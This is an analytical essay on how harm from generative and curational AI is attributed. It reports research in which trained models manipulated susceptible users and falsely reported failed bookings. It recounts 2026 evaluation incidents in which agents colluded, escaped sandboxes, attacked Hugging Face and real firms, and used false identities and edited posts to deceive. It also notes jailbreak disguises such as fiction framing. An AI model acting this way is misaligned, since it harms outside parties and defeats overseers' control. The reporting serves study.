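In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and two universities used software to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They judged that roughly 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a belief that someone was persecuting them. They could not follow users after the conversation, so they measured the potential for harm, not how many people were harmed. Users rated conversations with this kind of potential more favourably than average.

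### What training on approval can teach

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues had shown in late 2024 how approval of that kind could shape a model. Carroll had earlier simulated feeds that changed their users' preferences, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* tests a similar idea with a chatbot. The team took small language models with ordinary safety training and trained them further on ratings from other language models playing the users.

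In one setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage it. In another, the model was supposed to book travel through a system that sometimes failed, and it learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognize those users from what they wrote and to manipulate them, while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

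A made-up example shows why 2% is enough. Suppose every user rates an honest answer 6 out of 10. Susceptible users rate a harmful but flattering answer 9, and the rest rate it 2.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the honest answer | 6.00 |
| Gives everyone the harmful answer | 2.14 |
| Gives the harmful answer only to the susceptible 2% | 6.06 |

Training rewards the third policy because it gains three points in every conversation with a susceptible user and loses nothing elsewhere. The operator sees the average rise by 1%. A company that checked 50 random conversations would find one bad conversation on average.

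Williams and colleagues tried adding more safety training and using another model to remove manipulative examples. These remedies helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the manipulation. The researchers designed simulated users who would reward harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users do so. It also used much weaker models than today's and made user ratings the only goal, whereas commercial training combines many goals. About six months later, the GPT-4o update showed that adding user ratings to a commercial mix of goals could at least produce flattery.

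Engagement ranking has the same basic incentive, because it also rewards a system for getting a response that is easy to measure. Rewarding a thumbs-up doesn't prevent answers that harm people by pleasing them, though it may be safer than rewarding a click, since people click on things they regret. Milli and colleagues found that a feed built from what users said they wanted contained less anger.

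### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests of hacking ability, where developers switch off some of the safeguards that their public products have.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified weakness. OpenAI also meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

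The company had made this task harder than it realized. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs can't be broken into by the permitted route. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

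Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied their software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They used a security flaw in the same service to reach the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took some private data and code and got passwords and keys to parts of its systems.

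Within hours of the first messages, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so most of them didn't need to look for answers. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym, which mentions a second check on how an agent obtained its flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night, and the attack did nothing for their scores.

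METR found that agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Once, an agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, and it dropped the plan after another agent objected that this would be manipulative. METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to do so.

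OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access. According to a longer technical report from OpenAI, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The company had also built software to monitor models' reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

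Training also contributed. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had helped produce the main model involved, and found that the run had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems, which became more common as training went on. As with the thumbs-up ratings, the company had rewarded a measured result without always checking how the model got it. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual safeguards, meaning its normal instructions and software, could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

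METR's investigation was independent but limited. OpenAI chose which dates it covered and could remove confidential details, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where it notes otherwise. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

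### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models were told to find a flag by breaking into a fictional company, and that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The prompt set no limits on where they could look.

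The statement about the internet was false, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment had left the machines online. A model that came across a real company therefore had some reason to treat it as part of the exercise. Three models responded differently when evidence appeared that it was not.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company with the same name as a real one. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognized in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped because of this.

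Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where programmers download code. It needed an email address to register an account, and it tried to get money for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it collected there to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that the environment must be fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

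The third model, which Anthropic was using only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for most of what happened, since the prompt gave the models false information and asked them to attack something. This view is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's account of the four runs describes that reasoning in only two. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

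### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident that July. Its staff ran a hacking challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, in which an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations.

In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close to causing harm.

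Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had intended its agents to have internet access, so that they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed those instructions. Staff had also made a mistake in some of the prompts, which led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

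Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must have gone out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure probably overstates how often it would do so independently, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and it can't yet say when the agents reasoned as if their targets were real.

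### Three meanings of "on its own"

When people describe a system as acting on its own, they can mean that nobody predicted what it did, that nobody approved it, or that it broke an instruction. The meanings often come apart:

| Case | Did people fail to predict it? | Did it happen without approval? | Did it break an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references in Deloitte's report | The particular ones, though the risk was well known | Yes when the model wrote them, but staff then delivered the report | None that is known |
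| GPT-4o's flattery | Mostly, though some testers noticed something | OpenAI approved the update but not the flattery | It went against OpenAI's guidelines |
| ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine, as alleged | The parents say OpenAI could have foreseen the danger | Yes, since no person reviewed each reply | If the allegations are true, it went against OpenAI's safety rules |
| OpenAI's agents | The scale, though staff had seen warning signs | Yes | Yes |
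| Anthropic's models | Yes | Yes, for attacks on real companies | No, the prompt set no limits on where to look |
| AISI's agents | Yes, in kind and severity | Yes | None that was written down |

Lack of approval hardly distinguishes generative from curational AI. Nobody at X approves the position of each post in each person's feed, and a company that did would not need a ranking model. Whether a harm can be predicted depends on what people already know, so the answer changes as they learn more. A company that ran a similar hacking test today, with the same gaps in its monitoring, could hardly call the result unforeseeable. The same was true of Facebook after its data scientists had written their memos.

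A stricter test is whether the system broke an instruction. A ranker that promotes insults because they draw replies would not meet it, since it does exactly what its formula specifies. OpenAI's agents clearly do, because they had one permitted route, noted that they were leaving it and continued. But this test depends heavily on what someone remembered to write down. A human security tester who invented several people to deceive a stranger couldn't defend himself by saying that his contract hadn't forbidden it. If obvious but unwritten limits count as instructions, AISI's agents broke them too, and so did Opus 4.7 once its reasoning had identified the company as real.

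"On its own" may also suggest that a system has its own aims. Anthropic saw no evidence of that in its three incidents, and AISI attributes its agents' behaviour to persistence with the task they had been set. OpenAI's agents are a harder case. METR found that some deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, including one that called the choice altruistic in its reasoning. OpenAI suspects that the cooperation grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

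## How much recorded harm is blamed on people, and how much on AI?

Famous cases such as Grok's pictures and the attack on Hugging Face can't show how harm divides overall between people and AI, because they aren't a representative sample. Two related MIT projects have tried to count how often each is blamed, one in risks that experts have written about and the other in reported events. The experts blame AI slightly more often than people, while the share of reported events blamed on people has been growing. Both results depend on labelling rules under which the same event can be blamed on either people or AI.

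### What experts expect to go wrong

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents, each of which set out its own classification of the dangers of AI. They labelled the risks with a "causal taxonomy" of three variables:

- **Entity** is whatever caused the risk through a decision or action, either a human or an AI system. "Other" covers risks that arise from the two interacting and risks whose cause is unclear.
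- **Intent** is "intentional" if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and "unintentional" if it is an unexpected one. "Other" means that the document didn't specify.
- **Timing** is before or after the system's deployment, with "other" for both or unclear.

"Intentional" is broader here than in ordinary speech. A company that expects a harmful side effect and goes ahead anyway could count as causing it intentionally, even if it did not want the harm.

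Of the 1,725 risks, 1,480 came with enough information to label. Slattery's team attributed 42% of these to AI, 38% to people and about 20% to neither alone. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. Most of the risks (62%) arise after deployment, and these divide as follows, as percentages of all the labelled risks:

| Cause, after deployment | Intentional | Unintentional | Not specified |
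|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| AI | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Interaction or unclear | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The two largest groups match two familiar patterns, in which a person misuses a tool or a machine goes wrong by itself. Together they make up only 32% of the labelled risks. Including risks that follow the same patterns but occur before deployment or have unclear timing raises the share to about 43%, so more than half of the risks the experts describe fit neither pattern.

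These percentages are shares of the descriptions of harm, not of harm itself. Ten documents that warn about invented facts can add ten risks to the database, and one author who divides fraud into five kinds can add five. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record how likely or severe each risk is. One person labelled each risk, following the document's wording rather than their own view of the cause. We also can't use the figures to determine whether experts blame people more for curational AI than for generative AI, because 27 of the documents don't specify which type of AI they mean.

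### What the incident reports record

The AI Incident Tracker applies the same labels to events in the AI Incident Database, the public catalogue that Atherton helps to edit. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, the share of incidents with an intentional cause and the share attributed to people both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Reports about systems that generate images, voices or video have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of reported incidents. Across all years, the tracker labels about half of incidents as intentional.

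In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the risk category "malicious actors" accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those in 2025. This category overlaps heavily with the causal labels but is not one of them. More than three quarters of its incidents were "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", which also includes humiliating or sexual images.

The types of technology in the reports also changed at the same time. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, writes that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation algorithms were among the systems most often cited before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to all three combined.

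In this record, people have been blamed more as generative AI has spread, the opposite of what one would expect from the popular contrast. This is probably because a deepfake scam has an obvious scammer, while usually no one intends harm when a car fails to detect a cyclist.

AI's share of recorded harm can fall even when AI is going wrong more often. Suppose a database records 60 AI failures and 40 deliberate misuses in one year, then 90 failures and 160 misuses in the next. AI's share falls from 60% to 36%, although the number of failures has risen by half.

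### How a language model assigns the labels

There are too many reports for people to label by hand, so the tracker uses a language model. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes his original version, which called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model read the news reports, wrote a summary, listed the harms and chose the causal and other risk labels. In the second, it rated the severity of the harms from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The model also wrote a short justification for each label so a person could look for the source of an error.

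The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small check of the method. Two reviewers independently labelled ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one answer for each label. The project compared eight language models' labels with these answers. On the causal labels, every model matched the agreed answers more often than the two reviewers had originally matched each other.

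That is encouraging, but the comparison favours the models. Suppose the reviewers agreed on 20 of the 30 causal labels, and each reviewer's label became the final answer for five of the other 10. Each reviewer would then have matched the final answers on 25 labels. A model that matched 23 would score higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other but lower than either reviewer. Timing also makes the causal labels easier than they look. Only 2% of incidents in the whole database happened before deployment, so a model that always answered "after" would get nearly all the timing labels right.

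Other labels were harder to assign. The reviewers reached only "fair" agreement, on a standard scale, about how severe the harms were. On the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance until the project rewrote the instructions. The project tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, and it plans a larger study with some incidents held back for a fresh test.

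### One event, three answers

A perfectly consistent labeller would still have to decide which part of an event to label. Suppose a bakery owner asks a chatbot to write a damning review of a rival. The chatbot adds a false claim that the rival's cream cakes gave three customers food poisoning, and the owner posts the review without checking it. The company behind the chatbot had launched it after its testers warned that it invented facts about real businesses.

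| What the labeller looks at | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | Human | Intentional, since the owner wanted to hurt a rival | After deployment |
| The invented poisoning | AI | Unintentional, since nobody asked for a false claim | After deployment |
| The decision to launch | Human | Intentional, if a side effect that the company expected counts | Before deployment |

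Each answer fits the written definitions. The repository's guidance gives "generating harmful content" as an example of an AI cause and "improper use of AI systems" as an example of a human one, and the review fits both. I would label the owner's attack on the rival as directed harm and the poisoning claim as unrequested harm, but the taxonomy allows only one label per variable.

Real data show signs of the same problem. The AI Incident Database displays what appears to be an early run of Mylius's classifier on 988 incidents. The classifier attributed 699 of them (71%) to AI, 281 (28%) to people and 8 to neither. Yet it labelled 416 incidents intentional. At most 289 of those could be incidents it attributed to people or to neither, so it labelled at least 127 both intentional and caused by AI. Some of these may involve systems that people designed to deceive, but many are probably scams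 and fakes that people deliberately made with the software. Attributing just those 127 to people would raise people's share from 28% to 41%.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the database hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They consider this useful, since one taxonomy can describe the cause and another the harm, but ask whether a taxonomy of possible future risks can be adapted to a record of past events. Someone writing about the risk of "AI-generated fraud" can be vague about who commits it, while a journalist reporting an actual fraud usually has to be more specific.

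### Harms that never become incidents

A harm enters the database only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and reports it, and then somebody submits the report. Richards, Benn and Zilka explain in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that the two most prominent incident databases rely mainly on news and trade media. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, observed that incidents with more coverage are typically more damaging or more sensational. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI.

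Slow harms are especially likely to go unrecorded. One database, AIAAIC, defines an incident as a "sudden" event, which seems to exclude them. Broader definitions don't help much when journalists have no event to describe. The people whose opinions shifted in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X could not have reported an incident, because they didn't know what they would have thought with a different feed.

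The gap between worries and reports is largest for social and economic harm. More than three quarters of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed discuss socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as inequality and the concentration of power, but an earlier page of the tracker shows no more than three such incidents reported in any year. The experts may be worrying about things that haven't happened, but a database of news stories is a poor way to find out whether they are right.

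The missing harms probably also affect how blame is divided. When a feed gradually makes its users angrier, typically no one wanted that result, so leaving out such cases makes deliberate human harm look like a larger share of the total. A fraudulent advertisement may involve both kinds of AI, one to make the fake video and another to choose who sees it. The tracker lists one primary purpose per incident, so it would probably classify the advertisement as deepfake video and omit the system that delivered it.

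Even for events that do reach the news, a count mixes several quantities. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate them much as an epidemiologist would. Put as a formula, their point is that

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm is recorded

where exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could occur. They tried this on conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm.

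| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of conversations that went wrong | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

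By these estimates, each chatbot conversation became safer, but so many more people were having them that total harm still rose. Someone who saw only the database would conclude instead that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

The estimates are rough, and the millions are probably too high, because Mengesha's team applied OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots and OpenAI had measured bad replies on deliberately challenging conversations. When the team allowed for uncertainty, the model gave only a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. Even if the true number of bad replies were a hundred times smaller than the estimate, it would still be thousands of times larger than the number of database entries.

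Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem how to count harm that one system does to many people. A database might record Grok's millions of pictures as one incident and the swindling of one pensioner as another, and the two would then count equally in the headline percentages.

### Causes behind misuse and accidents

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that people tend to sort harms from AI into misuse and accidents, and that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. We look for a culprit after misuse and a technical fault after an accident. Better counting wouldn't solve this problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add structural causes, the incentives and circumstances that made the last step likely.

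One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency braking system, apparently under pressure to make the car perform well against competitors. The car's software also failed to identify her correctly, which on its own makes her death look like an accident. Fixing the software would not remove the competitive pressure on the engineers.

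AI can also change the pressures on people even when it works as designed and nobody misuses it. For example, if better image analysis let one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second country might be more tempted to fire first in a crisis.

The European parties that blamed Facebook's 2018 ranking weights for their negative posts were also describing a structural cause, since a party that stayed polite risked losing its audience to a rival. Slattery's taxonomy has a category for competition between AI developers, but labellers must still label the entity behind a structural harm as human, AI or "other", and they could defend any of the three.

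Structural explanations are risky because they can excuse anyone. A company can always say that competition left it no choice, and nobody can check what it would have done without competition. A reasonable test is whether a different person in the same position would probably have done the same thing. If so, punishing the one who did it won't prevent much. But structural pressure rarely removes all choice. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero while it still faced competition.

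### Can a harm be nobody's fault?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had made a more radical argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns follows rules that nobody wrote and that its maker may be unable to read.
3. The maker and the operator therefore can't always predict or control what it does.
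4. The machine isn't a moral agent, so blaming it makes no sense either.

No one could then fairly be held responsible for some harms. Matthias thought society had to face this gap or stop using such machines, and he didn't consider stopping realistic. His argument applies to curational AI as much as to generative AI, since a ranking model also learns from data how to rank items.

Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible is a more flexible practice than Matthias assumed. We can demand an explanation or a change in behaviour from someone who did not foresee the particular harm. I think the third step of the argument also requires too much foresight. A man who lets an aggressive dog run loose can predict that it may bite somebody, even if he can't predict whom. Similarly, the chatbot company in the bakery example couldn't have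 predicted the cream cakes, but its testers had told it to expect false claims about real businesses.

This reply is less convincing when a type of harm is new. Facebook, for instance, may not have deserved much blame for the first effects of its 2018 weights. The reply also doesn't resolve how to divide responsibility among the company that trains a model, the company that builds an app on it and the person who uses the app.

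People often assign blame, but not always to whoever had control. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over Herzberg's death. The safety driver, who according to investigators had been streaming a television show on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the blame, but she had not disabled the emergency braking. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

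## Which kind of system is easier to inspect, correct and stop?

How much blame a company deserves depends partly on whether anyone could have found the fault and fixed it. How much easier curational AI is to manage in practice varies a lot with what people are trying to do. It looks easier because its operator works with existing posts and a formula that staff wrote.

### What outsiders can see

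Belli points out that researchers can study a social media algorithm by collecting what it shows, at least where profiles are public, while only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. But a personalised feed is also private, even when the posts in it are public, so Milli's team needed a browser extension to record what Twitter showed each person. And some generated content is public, so researchers could estimate the number of sexualised images Grok posted on X.

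Researchers' access to social media data has also depended on the companies' goodwill. Belli notes that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, that Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. European law now gives researchers some rights to this data.

Researchers can audit a platform without the company's cooperation by using automated accounts that pretend to be users, a method called a sock-puppet audit. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, distinguishes this from a crowdsourced audit, which uses human participants. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of new accounts that each scrolled through 250 videos in four sessions about a day apart. One account in each pair served as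 a control, and the other differed in one respect, such as its location or how long it watched certain videos. The team also ran pairs that behaved identically, because TikTok shows even identical accounts somewhat different videos.

This design can isolate the effect of one action, which is almost impossible with real people. However, a bot's behaviour is artificial, and the platform may not treat it as a person. Mosnar's team requested TikTok's records on the team's bots and found that the recommender may have ignored their likes and follows in some tests. The findings also go out of date quickly. One of the studies the team repeated, from about three years earlier, had found that following an account had the strongest effect on recommendations, but in 2025 watching a video did. Repeating the work took one person about nine months, and choosing a different measure could produce a completely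 different result.

Data donation, in which people download their own records from a company and give them to researchers, solves the problem of artificial behaviour. The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) averaged 6 turns per conversation, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot logs. The difference matters for safety research because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

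Donors are not typical users, though. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full histories, but recruited only those who already did odd jobs on a crowdsourcing site and were willing to share. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), donors were more likely than non-donors to be single, had used the chatbots for longer and confided in them more. The records can also lack context. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used donated chats from Replika and Character.AI, two companion apps, but the files left out the characters' settings, so a disturbing reply might have come from the company's choices or from a personality the user had written.

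Researchers can also test a chatbot's model directly, without involving users, usually through an API, a connection for programmers that lets them send thousands of prompts cheaply. But the model behind the API may not behave like the product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat window. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points higher through the API than in the chat window. Adding the products' presumed system prompts hardly changed the average gap. Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, and they warn that the companies' terms may forbid the automated use of chat windows that such a comparison needs.

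Testing through an API can also overstate the harm in the chat window. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas over 20 turns. GPT-4o flattered, escalated or reinforced the delusions nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. When they tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests that outsiders who lack the resources to test a chatbot by hand can test a copy built on the same model if they check a small sample against the original, a step that looks essential given these results.

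Outsiders can see somewhat more of feeds than of chatbots, mainly because the posts and their authors are often public. They can't see much of the reasoning behind either.

### Checking content before anyone sees it

A platform could hold every post until somebody had checked it, but a chatbot company can't check answers that don't exist yet. In practice, Appel found that platforms mostly publish first and check later, whereas chatbot companies try to stop bad answers before users see them.

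A prompt filter, often used alongside an output filter, examines the request and can stop the model from answering. It can recognise a request to undress the woman in a photograph, but it would allow a request for a list of local dentists. If the model then invents a fraud conviction for one of them, the output filter may also miss it, because the text reads just like a report of a real conviction.

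Any filter will sometimes block something harmless (a false positive) and sometimes let something harmful through (a false negative). Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the operator can choose among three filter settings. All the numbers are invented.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that were harmful |
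|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (blocks 99% of harmful and 2% of harmless requests) | 990 | 10 | 19,980 | 5% |
| Medium (90% and 0.1%) | 900 | 100 | 999 | 47% |
| Loose (60% and 0.01%) | 600 | 400 | 100 | 86% |

The last column follows from the formula

share = h × c ÷ (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of all requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it blocks by mistake. Because h is tiny, even a small f produces a crowd of innocent users. At the strict setting, 19 of every 20 people the filter turns away have done nothing wrong, and some of them may be nurses asking about overdoses.

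A second filter helps less than it would if the two filters' misses were independent, because a disguise that fools one often fools the other. With independent misses, two filters that each missed 10% of harmful material would let only 1% past both. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video about a Grok scandal in July 2025, describes common disguises, such as putting a request in an odd format or presenting it as fiction. Grok at first refused to write about sexually assaulting Will Stancil, a political commentator, but did so after users called the scene hypothetical.

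Feed filters make the same two errors, but checking a single post can protect more people. Correctly removing a post protects everyone who would otherwise have seen it, and if the removal was a mistake, the author can appeal and a person can review it. A chatbot's filter has to judge each new answer within moments, usually for one reader. Curational AI therefore has the advantage in principle, but a platform benefits only if it pays for the checks. In 2015, Facebook had two Burmese-speaking reviewers, who could not have read all of Myanmar's posts before publication.

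### Changing a ranking weight, a prompt or a model

When X's staff change the weight on replies, they can calculate the immediate effect, as in the three-post example. They can run the new formula on yesterday's posts and see how every feed would have changed. They can predict people's reactions less accurately, as Facebook found with its 2018 weights.

A chatbot company can correct its model by retraining it on different text or with different ratings, or by changing the system prompt. Retraining changes the model's parameters and takes time and money. It also reflects human choices. For example, xAI told the people who rate Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology", according to a Business Insider investigation cited by CBS News. A new prompt costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, but the result depends on how the same model responds to it, which no formula can predict.

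xAI tried the cheap method repeatedly in 2025. In February, users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had not yet absorbed the company's culture, and said that xAI reverted the line once people pointed it out.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on employees and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

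The monitoring team did not prevent Grok's antisemitic posts in July. Over the holiday weekend, xAI had publicly told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a code update also gave Grok old instructions that the company had discarded. The next day Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about a Jewish-sounding surname and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed in the morning and switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

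In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI identified three lines in Grok's old instructions. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI found these lines through ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour went away. It concluded that they had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to copy the hatred in the threads it joined.

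| | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What a person did | Added an instruction without the required review | Released an update that brought back discarded instructions |
| What the instructions asked for | A particular response on a political topic | Blunt, engaging replies in the tone of the thread |
| What no known instruction asked for | Raising the topic in unrelated conversations | Praise for Hitler and attacks on Jews |

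In May, somebody at xAI instructed Grok to promote a view. Grok also raised that view in threads about baseball, which it probably wasn't told to do, although xAI's statement doesn't give the wording of the instruction. According to xAI, the instructions behind Grok's July replies were used by mistake, and the AI Incident Database accordingly labels that episode unintentional. But users directed some of the worst replies. Once screenshots began to spread, people competed to see what Grok would write, and Musk complained that it had been too compliant.

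Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history. A public prompt does make a system more open, and it exposed the February change, but it helps only if the company publishes everything the model receives.

Removing the old instructions ended the immediate crisis but didn't give xAI the chatbot it wanted. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025). He hoped a newly trained model would do better. The *New York Times* later put 41 political questions to Grok under its successive prompts. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to results quoted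 by FlowingData (2025). The reporters used the API, so the public version may have differed somewhat. By contrast, raising a ranking system's weight on replies lifts each post's score in proportion to its predicted replies and never lowers one.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* adds that a business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. Musk therefore had considerable influence over Grok's politics, but not precise control.

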